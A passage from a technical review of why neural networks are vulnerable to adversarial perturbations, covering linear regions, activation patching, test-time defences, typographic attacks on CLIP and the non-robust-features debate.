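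They used the algorithm to test the claim that a clean image and its FGSM copy share a linear region. They divided the number of linear pieces on the line between the two images by the line's length to get a density, and did the same for random perturbations of equal size. In one set of comparisons on normally trained networks, the FGSM line was typically 1.36 times as dense as the random one. The middle half of the ratios ranged from 0.99 to 1.76, so for roughly a quarter of the images the FGSM line was no denser than the random one. The median ratio was 1.22 for networks trained against PGD and 0.98 for networks trained with DiffAI, which aims for provable robustness.

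The gradient at the clean image was a poor guide to the gradients further along the line. Sotoudeh and Thakur compared it with the gradient in every piece of the line and found an average error above 250%. The many pieces therefore did not have the nearly equal slopes that a looser version of the claim would need.

They conclude that the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues rests on a false assumption. The single-region claim is clearly wrong for these networks. But the test used FGSM copies that had changed class, so one step along the clean image's gradient was enough to change the class even though the gradient changed a great deal along the way. The 250% figure measures change in the whole gradient, and some of that change may be at right angles to the attack, where it has no effect on the score. The experiment doesn't show that neurons switching on or off caused the errors.

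Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained with PGD, and especially with DiffAI, had up to five times fewer pieces than other networks for the same change in input. They leave open whether having fewer pieces makes a network robust or is merely a by-product of robust training.

### How much of the error comes from neurons that switch

*On Explaining Neural Network Robustness with Activation Path* (Jiang, 2023) examines how neurons switching on or off affects the output. A neuron is fixed if it has the same state for every input in a given set, such as a small ball around an image. Otherwise it is a float neuron.

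The output of a ReLU network is a sum over paths, each running through one neuron per layer. A path contributes its starting value times the weights along it, or nothing if one of its neurons is off. If all the neurons on a path are fixed, its contribution is affine in the input. The change in output between a clean and an attacked image therefore splits into a linear part from the fixed paths and a remainder from paths with at least one float neuron. In the two-neuron example, the move to (0.7, 0.4) leaves $h_1$ at 0.3 and raises $h_2$ from 0 to 0.1, so the whole 0.4 drop in output comes from the float path.

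Jiang's doctoral thesis, *Interpretability of Feed Forward Neural Network from Activation Perspective* (2024), applies the split to VGG16 networks on CIFAR-10 under FGSM at 8/255. In a normally trained network, the float part was larger for 9,962 test images. The attack reduced this network's accuracy from 93.05% to zero. When Jiang switched off every neuron whose state differed between the clean and the attacked image, accuracy on the attacked images rose to 85.08%. In a network trained against PGD at 8/255, the same procedure raised accuracy on the attacked images from 48.59% to 66.84%.

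These gains may not be strong evidence that the float neurons cause the errors, because the procedure uses the clean image to decide which neurons to keep. Pu and colleagues found that images of the same digit activate mostly the same neurons, so the choice of neurons may reveal much of the right answer. One could test this by choosing the neurons with a different clean image, sometimes of the same class and sometimes of another. A defender also cannot run the procedure, because they have only the attacked image.

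Jiang also estimated the number of float neurons near an image by adding random noise to 1,000 validation images, 1,000 times each. In the normally trained network, about 70% of first-layer neurons switched at least once, and the share fell with depth. Networks trained against PGD had more float neurons in their early layers than networks trained on noisy images, but in their deepest layers fewer than 5% of neurons were float neurons. These estimates are lower limits because an attack can switch neurons that random noise does not.

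In *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020) compute an upper limit on the number of linear regions that a ball around an input touches. Layer by layer, they bound how far each neuron's total can move when the input stays inside the ball. A neuron whose total is further from zero than its bound cannot switch. If $C$ neurons might switch, the ball touches at most $2^C$ regions. In the two-neuron example, a budget of 0.1 can move either total by at most 0.2. So $h_1$ stays on and only $h_2$ can switch, which means the ball touches at most two regions. Bounds of this kind are also a starting point for proofs of robustness.

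Zhu and colleagues tried the method on very small networks that distinguished the digits 0 and 4 in 6-by-6-pixel images. As training went on, the balls around more and more training images lay inside a single region, which suggests that the boundaries were moving away from the data. However, balls around training images still tended to contain more regions than balls around arbitrary points did.

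### Local complexity and delayed robustness

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, followed the movement of boundaries in larger networks and over much longer training. They measured it with local complexity, an estimate of how many neuron boundaries pass close to an input. To compute it, they choose $P$ random directions at right angles to one another and take two points on each, at a distance $r$ on either side of the input:

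$$x \pm r v_p, \qquad p = 1, \dots, P.$$

They run these $2P$ points through the network and count the neurons in each layer that are on for some of the points and off for others. The local complexity is the sum of these counts over the layers. Most of their experiments use 25 directions and a radius of 0.005.

The count depends on which directions are sampled. In the two-neuron example with $r = 0.08$, points along the two input axes change the total of $h_2$ by only 0.08, which is too little to switch it on, while points along the diagonals change it by about 0.11, which is enough. Averaging over many inputs reduces this variation, but 25 directions still leave most of a 3,072-dimensional space unexplored.

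In most of Humayun and colleagues' experiments, local complexity around the data fell, rose while the network was learning to fit its training set, and then fell again. They call the last phase region migration. To see where the region boundaries went, they drew all of them on a plane through three MNIST training images. Late in training, large regions surrounded the images, and the boundaries had become concentrated near the line where the predicted class changes.

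Robustness rose during the same phase. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without attacks began to resist PGD after about 10,000 training steps. After about 200,000 steps, its accuracy under attack almost equalled its ordinary test accuracy. They call this delayed robustness, by analogy with grokking, in which a network starts to do well on new data long after fitting its training data. They saw it in several image networks and in a small GPT-style language model trained on Shakespeare.

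Larger regions could make a network more robust by removing nearby boundaries like that of $h_2$, which brought the error closer than the local map suggested. But robustness also depends on the slope within the region and the gap between the logits. A purely linear classifier has no boundaries where neurons turn on or off, so its local complexity is zero everywhere, yet many tiny input changes can still add up to cause a misclassification.

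The measurement also covers a much smaller neighbourhood than the attack. The smallest PGD budget in the experiments was 0.03 per pixel value, which lets an attacker move a CIFAR-10 image a straight-line distance of about 1.7. This is more than 300 times the measurement's radius of 0.005. Humayun and colleagues report similar training curves with larger radii. However, larger neighbourhoods become more distorted as they pass through the layers, which makes the count less reliable.

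There is also reason to doubt the robustness figures. The smallest perturbation budget Humayun and colleagues used is close to 8/255, at which even the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues was far less accurate than on clean images. It would be surprising if long ordinary training closed that gap almost entirely. Long training can also enlarge the logits enough to cause gradient masking, and Humayun and colleagues tested only with PGD, using 10 steps on every dataset except MNIST.

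The effect also depends on leaving out batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales each neuron's totals using their average and spread over a batch of training images. Humayun and colleagues show that batch normalisation pulls neuron boundaries toward the training data. Adding it prevented or greatly postponed delayed robustness, and in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, local complexity kept rising. Without batch normalisation, wider and deeper networks and more training data made region migration happen earlier, while training on random labels delayed it. They have no theory of why the migration happens so late.

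### Massive activations push inputs away from the boundaries

Fahradyan and colleagues propose massive activations as a mechanism for region migration. These are the few very large activations, which reach about 15,000 in their ResNet-18.

The argument starts from the distance formula, with $x$ now standing for the input to one layer. If a single entry $x_k$ is huge, the term $w_k x_k$ dominates a neuron's total and pushes it far from zero. Fahradyan and colleagues prove this under two assumptions. All the other entries together must be small, with $\|x_{-k}\| < \eta |x_k|$ for some $\eta$ between 0 and 1, where the subscript $-k$ means "without entry $k$". And every neuron $i$ in the layer must give the large entry enough weight, $|w_{i,k}| > \eta \|w_{i,-k}\|$. Then every boundary is more than $\delta$ away whenever

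$$|x_k| > \max_i \frac{\delta \|w_i\| + |b_i|}{|w_{i,k}| - \eta \|w_{i,-k}\|}.$$

Suppose that $\eta$ is 0.1 and that a neuron has a constant of 0.5, a weight of 0.2 on the large entry, and other weights whose norm is 1. The large entry must exceed about 15 to keep the neuron's boundary more than 1 away. If the weight on the large entry is 0.11 instead, the entry must exceed about 150, and if the weight is 0.1 or less, the proof no longer applies. The guarantee for the whole layer therefore fails if even one neuron has too small a weight on the large entry.

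Extending the result to a whole network assumes fully connected layers with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. ReLU outputs are never negative, so a large positive entry can't shrink from layer to layer. The perturbation may grow too, by a factor of up to $1 + \alpha$ per layer, where $\alpha$ is the largest norm of any weight matrix. If $\alpha$ is 1, the proof must allow for a perturbation 512 times as large by the tenth layer.

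The proof doesn't cover attention or normalisation, which transformers rely on. Normalisation rescales a token's activations before they reach the neurons, so a growing entry cannot increase the size of the neurons' totals indefinitely. The growing entry could instead protect the network by causing normalisation to shrink all the other entries, along with any perturbation they carry.

Local complexity fell in the same training runs in which massive activations and robust accuracy rose together. These included runs of a small GPT model and of Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. Many things change during training, so the timing of these changes doesn't show that one caused another.

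Fahradyan and colleagues therefore set the largest activations in trained networks to zero and compared the effect with zeroing the same number of randomly chosen activations. They measured accuracy and consistency, which is the share of predictions that stay the same under attack, whether right or wrong.

| Network | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
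| ViT Tiny | none | 71.9% | 39.8% | 47.6 |
| | top 4 | 59.4% | 21.9% | 62.0 |
| | random 4 | 71.7% | 38.8% | 47.2 |
| GPT | none | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
| | top 4 | 26.0% | 1.95% | 43.1 |
| | random 4 | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |
| Pythia 160M | none | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| | top 6 | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| | random 6 | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

Local complexity rose in all three networks without their largest activations, as expected from the distance argument. In a small MNIST network, zeroing the dominant activation before the last layer raised the number of regions on a flat slice from 3,083 to 4,558. This is fairly good evidence that massive activations keep boundaries away from the data.

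The evidence that these large activations also cause robustness is weaker, because zeroing them damages the network in other ways. The GPT model lost more than half of its accuracy, which may have left such small gaps between its top logits that almost any attack would change its answer. Zeroing random activations is a weak control, because ordinary activations are much smaller and removing them does little damage. A stricter control would damage the GPT model by other means until its accuracy also fell to 26%, and then compare consistency. ViT Tiny provides more convincing evidence, because it lost about a sixth of its accuracy but nearly half of its consistency.

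Fahradyan and colleagues also used very small attacks. They limited perturbations to 0.03 on MNIST, a tenth of the usual limit, and to 0.0025 on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet), which is less than one step on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. For the language models, they perturbed the numbers that represent each token by at most 0.01 for GPT and 0.001 for Pythia 160M. They used AutoAttack instead of PGD alone, but ran its gradient attacks for only 10 steps. Their AutoAttack results at 0.0025 cannot confirm the delayed robustness that Humayun and colleagues reported at 0.03 and above.

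### Why attacks can raise activations that protect the network

Bai and colleagues found that attacks generally raise activation magnitudes in normally trained networks. This seems to conflict with the idea that large activations protect a network, but the two can concern different activations. Fahradyan and colleagues recount that massive activations in language models usually sit at the same few positions and hardly depend on the input. Replacing them with their average values barely affects a model, but setting them to zero seriously harms it. They act like a large constant that the network adds to each neuron's total.

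Suppose a massive activation contributes 200 to a neuron's total and the ordinary activations together contribute −3. An attack that raises the ordinary contribution to 3 moves the total from 197 to 203, and the neuron stays on. Without the massive activation, the same attack would move the total from −3 to 3 and switch the neuron on. An average over all channels mixes the two kinds of activation, so a rise in the average doesn't show whether neurons have become easier or harder to switch.

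Large activations don't act like a constant in every network. In the small MNIST network, they appeared at different positions for different digits, so they carry information about the class. An attack that turns a 3 into an 8 would probably have to weaken the large activations for 3 and strengthen those for 8. Attacks can also shrink the largest activations, as *Robustness Tokens* reported for DINOv2 and OpenCLIP. If those activations do keep neurons far from their on/off boundaries, shrinking them would make it easier to switch neurons that haven't yet switched.

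## Finding the units that carry an attack to the output

A unit whose activation changes a lot under attack may not contribute to the error. *Explainable Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks Using Activation Profiles* (2021) describes an attack that made a digit classifier read a 0 as a 9. In one convolutional layer, four units shifted from their usual response to a 0 toward their usual response to a 9. Several others also changed strongly but did not seem to influence the choice between the two digits. All of these units would score highly on neuron sensitivity. To tell them apart, researchers calculate each unit's effect on the logits, or alter the unit directly and observe the output.

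### Contribution at the last layer

At the last layer the calculation is exact, because each logit is a weighted sum of the activations. Suppose an attack changes the activations from $h$ to $h'$. The wrong class $t$ then gains on the right class $y$ by

$$\sum_k (w_{t,k} - w_{y,k})\,(h'_k - h_k),$$

and each term is the contribution of one unit. The earlier four-channel example divided the change in the gap between the two logits among its channels in this way. Li and colleagues point out that a very active neuron can still contribute little, because its weight for the class may be close to zero.

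This sum doesn't work for earlier layers. An early unit affects the logits through many later units, and its effect depends on which of those are on. Two early changes can be harmless separately but cause an error together if only their combined effect pushes a later ReLU's input above zero.

### Datapaths

One way to handle these interactions is to search for a whole route through the network. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, define an image's datapath as the smallest set of channels that preserves the network's prediction without the help of the others. They look for the set $F_s$ that minimises

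$$\big(p(x) - p(x; F_s)\big)^2 + \lambda\, |F_s|,$$

where $p(x)$ is the normal prediction, $p(x; F_s)$ is the prediction using only the channels in $F_s$, and $\lambda$ is the price of including one more channel. Nobody can try every subset of a large network's channels. Cao and colleagues therefore give each channel a number between 0 and 1 that says how much of it to keep, and find these numbers by gradient descent.

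The smallest set need not be unique. In a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, Cao and colleagues found two almost equally good datapaths for the same picture of a deer, each containing a different channel that detected the deer's head. Two images can therefore appear to have different datapaths only because the search picked different duplicate channels. To reduce this problem, they extract one image's datapath first, then add a penalty for choosing different channels when they extract the next.

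They tried the method on ResNet-101 with a member of the team that had won two adversarial attack competitions in 2017. The expert chose a photograph of a panda's head that an attack had caused the network to classify as a guenon, a kind of monkey. The tool compared the datapaths for the clean panda, the attacked panda and a real monkey. The attacked panda's path left the clean panda's at an early layer and joined the monkey's near the output.

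At the layer where the first two paths had clearly separated, the expert found a channel that detects round black patches. It responded to the panda's ear in the clean image but not in the attacked one. The expert traced this back to an earlier channel for black-and-white boundaries, which no longer picked up the outline of the ear. In the attacked image, a channel that detects animals' eyes responded to a spot in the top right corner, and a later channel then responded to a monkey's face there.

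This account of one error is plausible, but the expert reached it by following the largest differences from layer to layer. A direct test would be to put the boundary channel's clean activations back into the attacked run and see whether the answer returned to "panda".

The pattern also seems uncommon. Cao and colleagues counted it as present only if the attacked image's path moved steadily from the original class toward the wrong one over the last eight layers. Across 100 ImageNet classes, they found it for about 4% of attacked images when they used the wrong-class photograph with the most similar path. An older extraction method found it for about 1%. Nobody knows the correct path for an image, so a method scores well on this measure by finding the pattern its designers expected.

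### Changing a unit and rerunning the network

To test whether a unit matters, a researcher can change its activation and rerun the rest of the network. There are three common ways to do this: set the activation to zero, replace it with the unit's average over many images, or copy it from another run, which is called activation patching. In the version that *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) describes, the researcher copies a clean activation into the run that went wrong. The result is the change in $d$, the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. It is often given as a fraction:

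$$\text{patch effect} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{attacked}}}{d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{attacked}}}.$$

A value of 1 means that the patch fully restores the clean difference, and 0 means that it has no effect.

In the four-channel example, $d$ is 1.97 for the clean image and −0.10 for the attacked one. The table shows the value of $d$ after changing one channel. The answer is right whenever $d$ is positive.

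| Channel | Attacked run, channel set to zero | Attacked run, clean value copied in | Clean run, attacked value copied in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.70 | 0.30 | 1.57 |
| 2 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 1.97 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.17 |

Setting channel 1 to zero makes the attacked result much worse, while restoring its clean value corrects the answer. Zeroing removes everything the channel contributes, including the evidence for the right class that survived the attack. Zeroing therefore measures how much the network relies on a unit, which may differ from how much the attack exploited it.

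The effect also depends on the direction of copying. Copying the clean value of channel 1, 3 or 4 alone into the attacked run corrects the answer, but copying any one attacked value into the clean run leaves the answer correct. Copying the attacked values of channels 3 and 4 together only lowers $d$ to 0.30. The error requires the attacked values of all three channels.

Replacing a unit's activation with its average keeps the unit's usual contribution and removes only what is specific to the image. This disrupts the network less than zeroing when the unit is always strongly active, as with massive activations. But a unit that is usually at 0 and occasionally at 10 may hardly ever take its average value.

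All three changes disturb the network, which would alter the output somewhat whichever units the researcher picked. The researcher therefore needs to compare the result with the effect of changing the same number of random units in the same layer, preferably ones with activations of similar size.

Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and unmasking feature-level vulnerabilities of CNNs to adversarial perturbations*, tested every possible set of channels in the first convolutional layer. For each set, they replaced the activations from clean images with those from attacked images, using only images that the network had classified correctly. Their ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 has 16 channels in this layer. Replacing one channel lowered accuracy by up to 19 percentage points, and replacing the worst set of three lowered it by 98, though most of the 560 sets of three had little effect. In a larger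 network with 32 first-layer channels, certain sets of four lowered accuracy by more than 50 points. In a small network that distinguishes 3s from 7s, accuracy fell severely only when almost half of the 16 channels were replaced.

These results used an automatic version of PGD. Coppola and Lee repeated the CIFAR-10 test with two other attacks, Carlini–Wagner and HopSkipJump. The same channels had the largest effect on the logits, but breaking the network now took nearly all 16 channels. This is probably because both attacks search for the smallest change that alters the answer. Like the attack in the table, they only just succeed, so leaving a few channels clean is enough to undo them. PGD uses its full perturbation budget, so it can change the input more than is needed to alter the answer.

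Researchers have also restored clean activations in attacked runs. *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration* (2019) reports an attack that reduced VGG-16's accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images from 69% to 25%. Restoring the half of a layer's channels ranked most susceptible brought accuracy back to at least 84% of its clean level. However, restoring that many channels would probably undo much of the attack even if they were chosen at random.

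In their Stanford student project, *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, Rathi and Yu restored one channel at a time in GoogLeNet for 256 attacked images. Restoring the best channel for an image typically recovered about a fifth of the logit difference, but 184 different channels were best for at least one image. Nearly all were in later layers. This is compatible with Coppola and Lee's result for the first layer, because restoring one early channel leaves the attack in all the other early channels, while a late channel can combine their effects and pass the result almost directly to the logits.

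### Redundancy and unnatural states

A unit may matter even if changing it has no effect. Suppose two channels both detect a deer's head. Zeroing either one may change nothing because the other still works, so testing them one at a time would miss both. Testing sets of channels avoids this, but the number of sets grows very quickly with the number of channels. Coppola and Lee could test all roughly 65,000 combinations of 16 channels, but with 32 channels they stopped at sets of four.

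A large effect can also mislead, because the change may put the network in a state that no real input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that copying individual activations between inputs will eventually produce such a state unless the natural activations form a box aligned with the axes.

Their simplest case has two activations, $a$ and $b$, which always lie within a circle, say of radius 1 centred at zero. One image gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Taking $a$ from the first and $b$ from the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Suppose a later unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1.5)$. Inside the circle $a + b$ never exceeds 1.42, so no natural image switches this unit on, but the patched state does. If the unit pushes the output in the direction the researcher expected,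 the experiment seems to confirm a mechanism that the network never uses.

Grant and colleagues also measured such departures under three widely used intervention methods, but they don't conclude that the methods are invalid. A departure has no effect on the output if the next layer's weights cancel it, and whether it matters depends on the claim being tested.

Coppola and Lee's experiment combines three attacked channels with 13 clean ones, a state that neither the clean nor the attacked image produces. It therefore shows that attacking those three channels would be enough to break the network, but not that the same three cause the error in an ordinary attack, which changes all 16.

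### Keeping only the neurons for the predicted class

A more practical test is whether knowing which units matter helps to repair the network. Xu and colleagues reported preliminary results in which masking attack-sensitive units associated with the target class improved robustness but slightly reduced accuracy on clean inputs. Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, developed this idea into a full defence that works on adversarially trained networks without further training.

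Kulkarni and Weng first examined five such networks on CIFAR-10. Successful attacks lowered the activations of neurons important to the correct class by 33% on average and raised the activations of those important to the wrongly predicted class by about as much. Other neurons' activations hardly changed. In failed attacks, activations fell further for the correct class's neurons, by 48%, but did not rise on average for the neurons of other classes. Weakening the correct class's neurons was therefore not enough to cause an error, so they tried to block the rise in the others.

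To do this, they need to know which neurons matter for each class. Their first ranking zeroes one neuron at a time and measures the average fall in the class's logit:

$$I_{c,j} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in c}\big[z_c(x) - z_c^{(-j)}(x)\big],$$

where $z_c^{(-j)}$ is the logit of class $c$ with neuron $j$ set to zero, and the average covers images of that class. If only pooling and a linear layer follow, this is simply the neuron's average activation times its weight for the class.

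The second ranking uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned images to score how well an image matches a text. CLIP scores each training image against a class name such as "cat", and a neuron ranks highly for cats if its activations across the images follow these scores. This ranking takes 2 minutes for 512 neurons, compared with 28 minutes for the first, but it measures a neuron's association with the class rather than its effect on the output.

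At test time, the network processes each image twice. The first pass, on a slightly noisy copy, gives a provisional class. In the second pass, the defence keeps the neurons in the penultimate layer that rank highest for that class and sets nearly all the others to zero. For CIFAR-10, it keeps 50 neurons, out of 512 in a ResNet-18. The mask that selects these neurons is a smooth function of the first pass's output, so a gradient attack can backpropagate through both passes.

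If the first pass gives the wrong class, the mask keeps the wrong neurons, so an attacker can ignore the mask and fool the original network. Kulkarni and Weng tested for this weakness with nine attacks. They ran three on the defended network and six on the original network, then gave the adversarial examples from those six to the defended network. An image counts as robust only if all nine attacks fail. The table gives accuracy before and after adding the defence with the first ranking.

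| Network | Clean images | AutoAttack | All nine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 85.36% → 85.17% | 56.17% → 59.61% | 56.12% → 57.88% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 62.02% → 62.04% | 27.15% → 32.06% | 27.12% → 30.12% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 64.10% → 64.10% | 34.62% → 37.36% | 34.62% → 35.48% |

The three-point gain on CIFAR-100 is the largest reported under all nine attacks, and most gains are between one and two points. The choice of neurons matters. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, keeping 50 random neurons per class gave 56.15%, almost the same as no defence. The CLIP ranking, which is based on association, gave 57.46% and worked nearly as well as the ranking based on intervention.

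The noise is also essential. Without it, accuracy under all nine attacks fell to 56.12%, the same as for the undefended network. Accuracy under AutoAttack alone was 58.59%, so testing with only that attack would have made this version of the defence look successful.

The remaining gain is also open to doubt, because none of the nine attacks targets only the noisy first pass. With noise and no mask, the network scored 56.14%, so attacks can fool a noisy pass about as often as a normal one. Giving those same images to the full defence would often make it keep the wrong neurons, which could remove most of the gain.

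### Silencing the attention heads that read text

CLIP can also classify images itself, by checking which class name best matches a picture. This makes it easy to fool with writing. If someone sticks a note with another object's name on a banana, CLIP may give that object as its answer. This kind of change, called a typographic attack, is plainly visible, so it exceeds the small limits on image changes used elsewhere in this field, but the right answer is still "banana".

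Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for the parts of CLIP's vision transformer that pass information about text in an image to the CLS token. They first trained a linear classifier on the CLS token after each layer. The object's class became gradually easier to read from the token, while the written word became readable abruptly in the second half of the network.

They then examined the attention heads. Each layer has several, and each head assigns a weight to every image patch and adds a weighted mix of information from the patches to the CLS token. Hufe and colleagues added words to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and scored each head by

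$$T = \sum_x \frac{\text{attention to patches with text in } x}{\text{attention to all patches in } x}.$$

A few heads scored far above the rest. The top head in the smallest model also gave more weight to the patches of some supposedly text-free photographs, many of which contained watermarks or copyright tags.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that finding which parts of a model drive its output requires an intervention, because attention weights alone don't show this. Hufe and colleagues intervened by forcing the selected heads to take more of their input from the CLS token and less from the patches, which reduced the written word's influence on the answer. Shifting attention back to the patches made the attack stronger.

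The repair removes these heads' contributions to the CLS token. It tries the heads in order from highest score to lowest and keeps a removal only if accuracy improves on images with misleading text. It stops when accuracy on ordinary images has dropped by one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row bring no improvement. It removed 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model, and no more than about a tenth of the heads in any model.

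On ImageNet photographs with added words, accuracy rose by 17 to 22 points across five model sizes, including from 46.9% to 66.8% in the smallest model. The procedure chose its heads using images of this kind, so photographs of objects with handwritten notes are a better test. On the largest set of those, accuracy rose by 12 to 17 points. In a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions, the repair raised accuracy from 62.1% to 81.4% on one set of images with misleading text, and did not lower accuracy on the unaltered images.

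The models lost little accuracy on ordinary images. Accuracy on ImageNet photographs without added text changed by less than one percentage point in every model, and the largest loss on any ordinary test was 1.74 points, on types of aircraft. As expected, the models became much worse at reading. The smallest model's accuracy on a word-recognition test fell from 55.5% to 25.0%.

Hufe and colleagues also tested a simpler defence, which runs a text detector on each image and blurs whatever it finds. On the main test, blurring beat removing heads in all five models, most clearly in the second largest (79.6% against 68.8%). However, blurring requires running the detector on every image, while removing heads adds no work once they are chosen.

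Hufe and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack, arguing that typographic attacks have no gradient to follow. But an attacker could still try different words, fonts and positions and keep whatever works, much as Square Attack does with pixels. The repair also does not change the patch tokens. Systems such as LLaVA, which answers questions about images, use those tokens, so misleading text may still reach these systems.

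## Explaining why small perturbations move the activations so far

Knowing which units carry an attack to the output does not explain why changing each pixel by a few steps out of 255 moves those units so much. There are two main explanations. The first is that images contain patterns that predict the label well but are so faint that a tiny perturbation can reverse them. The second is that a network layer that represents more features than it has dimensions must let them overlap, so small changes to many features can add up to a large change in one.

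### Useful but fragile features

The first explanation comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, such as how furry an image looks, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature $f$ is useful if it agrees with the label on average, so that $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0$. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for every input:

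$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A feature that passes the first test and fails the second is useful but non-robust.

Suppose an input has two features. The first averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. After scaling, the first scores 0.71 for usefulness and the second 0.89, so the second is the better predictor even though its values are smaller. If an attacker can change each value by up to 0.2, the first score drops to 0.57 and the second to −0.89, so the second feature now predicts the wrong class as strongly as it had predicted the right one.

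The example also shows how a small perturbation can move activations so far. A network has to amplify a faint signal to use it. Here the scaling multiplies the second value by about 9 and the first by 0.7, so the same change of 0.2 moves the second feature by 1.8 and the first by only 0.14. Ordinary training rewards accuracy on clean data and does not penalise reliance on fragile features.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether they could make a network robust by removing such features from its training data. They recorded an adversarially trained network's penultimate-layer activations for each CIFAR-10 training image. For each training image, they then adjusted the pixels of an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same activations, and gave it the training image's label. The adjusted images should contain mainly the features that the robust network uses. A new network trained on these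 images without attacks did well on clean test images and resisted attacks. When they built the images from a normally trained network's activations instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

This is good evidence that robustness depends partly on the data, but the method still requires adversarial training to produce the first robust network.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

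Their best-known experiment tests whether networks can learn from the fragile features alone. They perturb a picture of a cat until a normally trained network classifies it as a dog, then label it "dog". To a person, the picture is a mislabelled cat. They do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

In one version, each image gets a random new class. In the other, the new class depends on the old one: for example, every cat becomes a dog. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary test images.

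| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking because a network that learned from the visible content would call every cat a dog and score close to zero. The new network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for ordinary photographs.

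Results from the random version are harder to interpret, because a perturbation toward "dog" may add faint traces of robust dog features as well as fragile ones. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. The fixed version is much less open to this objection, because its strong visible features consistently point to the wrong class.

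### Attacks that carry no useful features

Not all adversarial examples work this way. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks that fool one network without using features that other networks respond to. The attacks use PGD with a loss that pushes the target network toward the wrong class and ten other networks, trained on the same data from different starting weights, toward the right one.

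At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, these attacks fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, about as often as ordinary PGD. But they fooled a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD. They were also useless as training data in the fixed-label experiment, where a network trained on them scored 2.5% on the true labels, compared with 23.7% for one trained on PGD images.

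Nakkiran also made a dataset with no fragile features. Each image is all black or all white, with a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. The pixel values are near −1 or 1, so a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But after a ResNet-18 had fit 10,000 of these images almost perfectly, including the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its prediction on nearly every test image. The network had still been robust after one pass through the training data, so it probably became fragile later by bending its decision boundary to fit the wrong labels.

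Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed fragile features were the only cause. As long as some attacks exploit real patterns in the data, fixing the other flaws won't make networks robust. The two results are compatible because PGD mostly finds attacks that use real patterns, and researchers can find others that don't if they look for them.

### How overlapping features add up

The second explanation uses "feature" in a different sense, for a direction in a layer's activation space. Suppose the activations are a sum of feature directions $v_i$, each of length 1, and $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$:

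$$h = \sum_i a_i v_i.$$

To read off how strongly feature $j$ is present, the next layer projects $h$ onto $v_j$. Since $v_j \cdot v_j = 1$, multiplying out gives

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

The first term is the feature itself, and the sum is interference from the other features. If the layer has at least as many dimensions as features, the directions can all be at right angles, in which case the interference vanishes. With more features than dimensions, some directions have to overlap.

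Now suppose that 100 other features each overlap the target by 0.1, and that an attacker can change every feature's strength by up to 0.05. Without overlap, the target's readout could move by only 0.05. With overlap, it can move by

$$0.05 + 100 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.55,$$

which is eleven times as far.

This depends heavily on the norm. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the attacker must divide a fixed total among the 101 features, and the best division increases the movement by a factor of only $\sqrt{1 + 100 \times 0.1^2} \approx 1.41$. If each feature instead moves up or down by 0.05 at random, most of the interference cancels, and the readout typically moves by only about 0.07. Overlap can therefore make a network very sensitive to a coordinated attack while barely affecting its response to noise.

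Networks can remove interference on ordinary inputs, which activate few features at once. If three of the other features are on at strength 1, they add 0.3 to the readout, and adding a constant of −0.3 before a ReLU cancels this. If an attack adds another 0.55, the constant is too small to cancel the total, and the ReLU's output is positive.

### Changing superposition in toy networks

Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition causes vulnerability in the toy networks described earlier, which compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. Each network computes $h = Wx$ and then $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$. It stores more features when they are sparser, because overlap between features that rarely occur together rarely hurts reconstruction.

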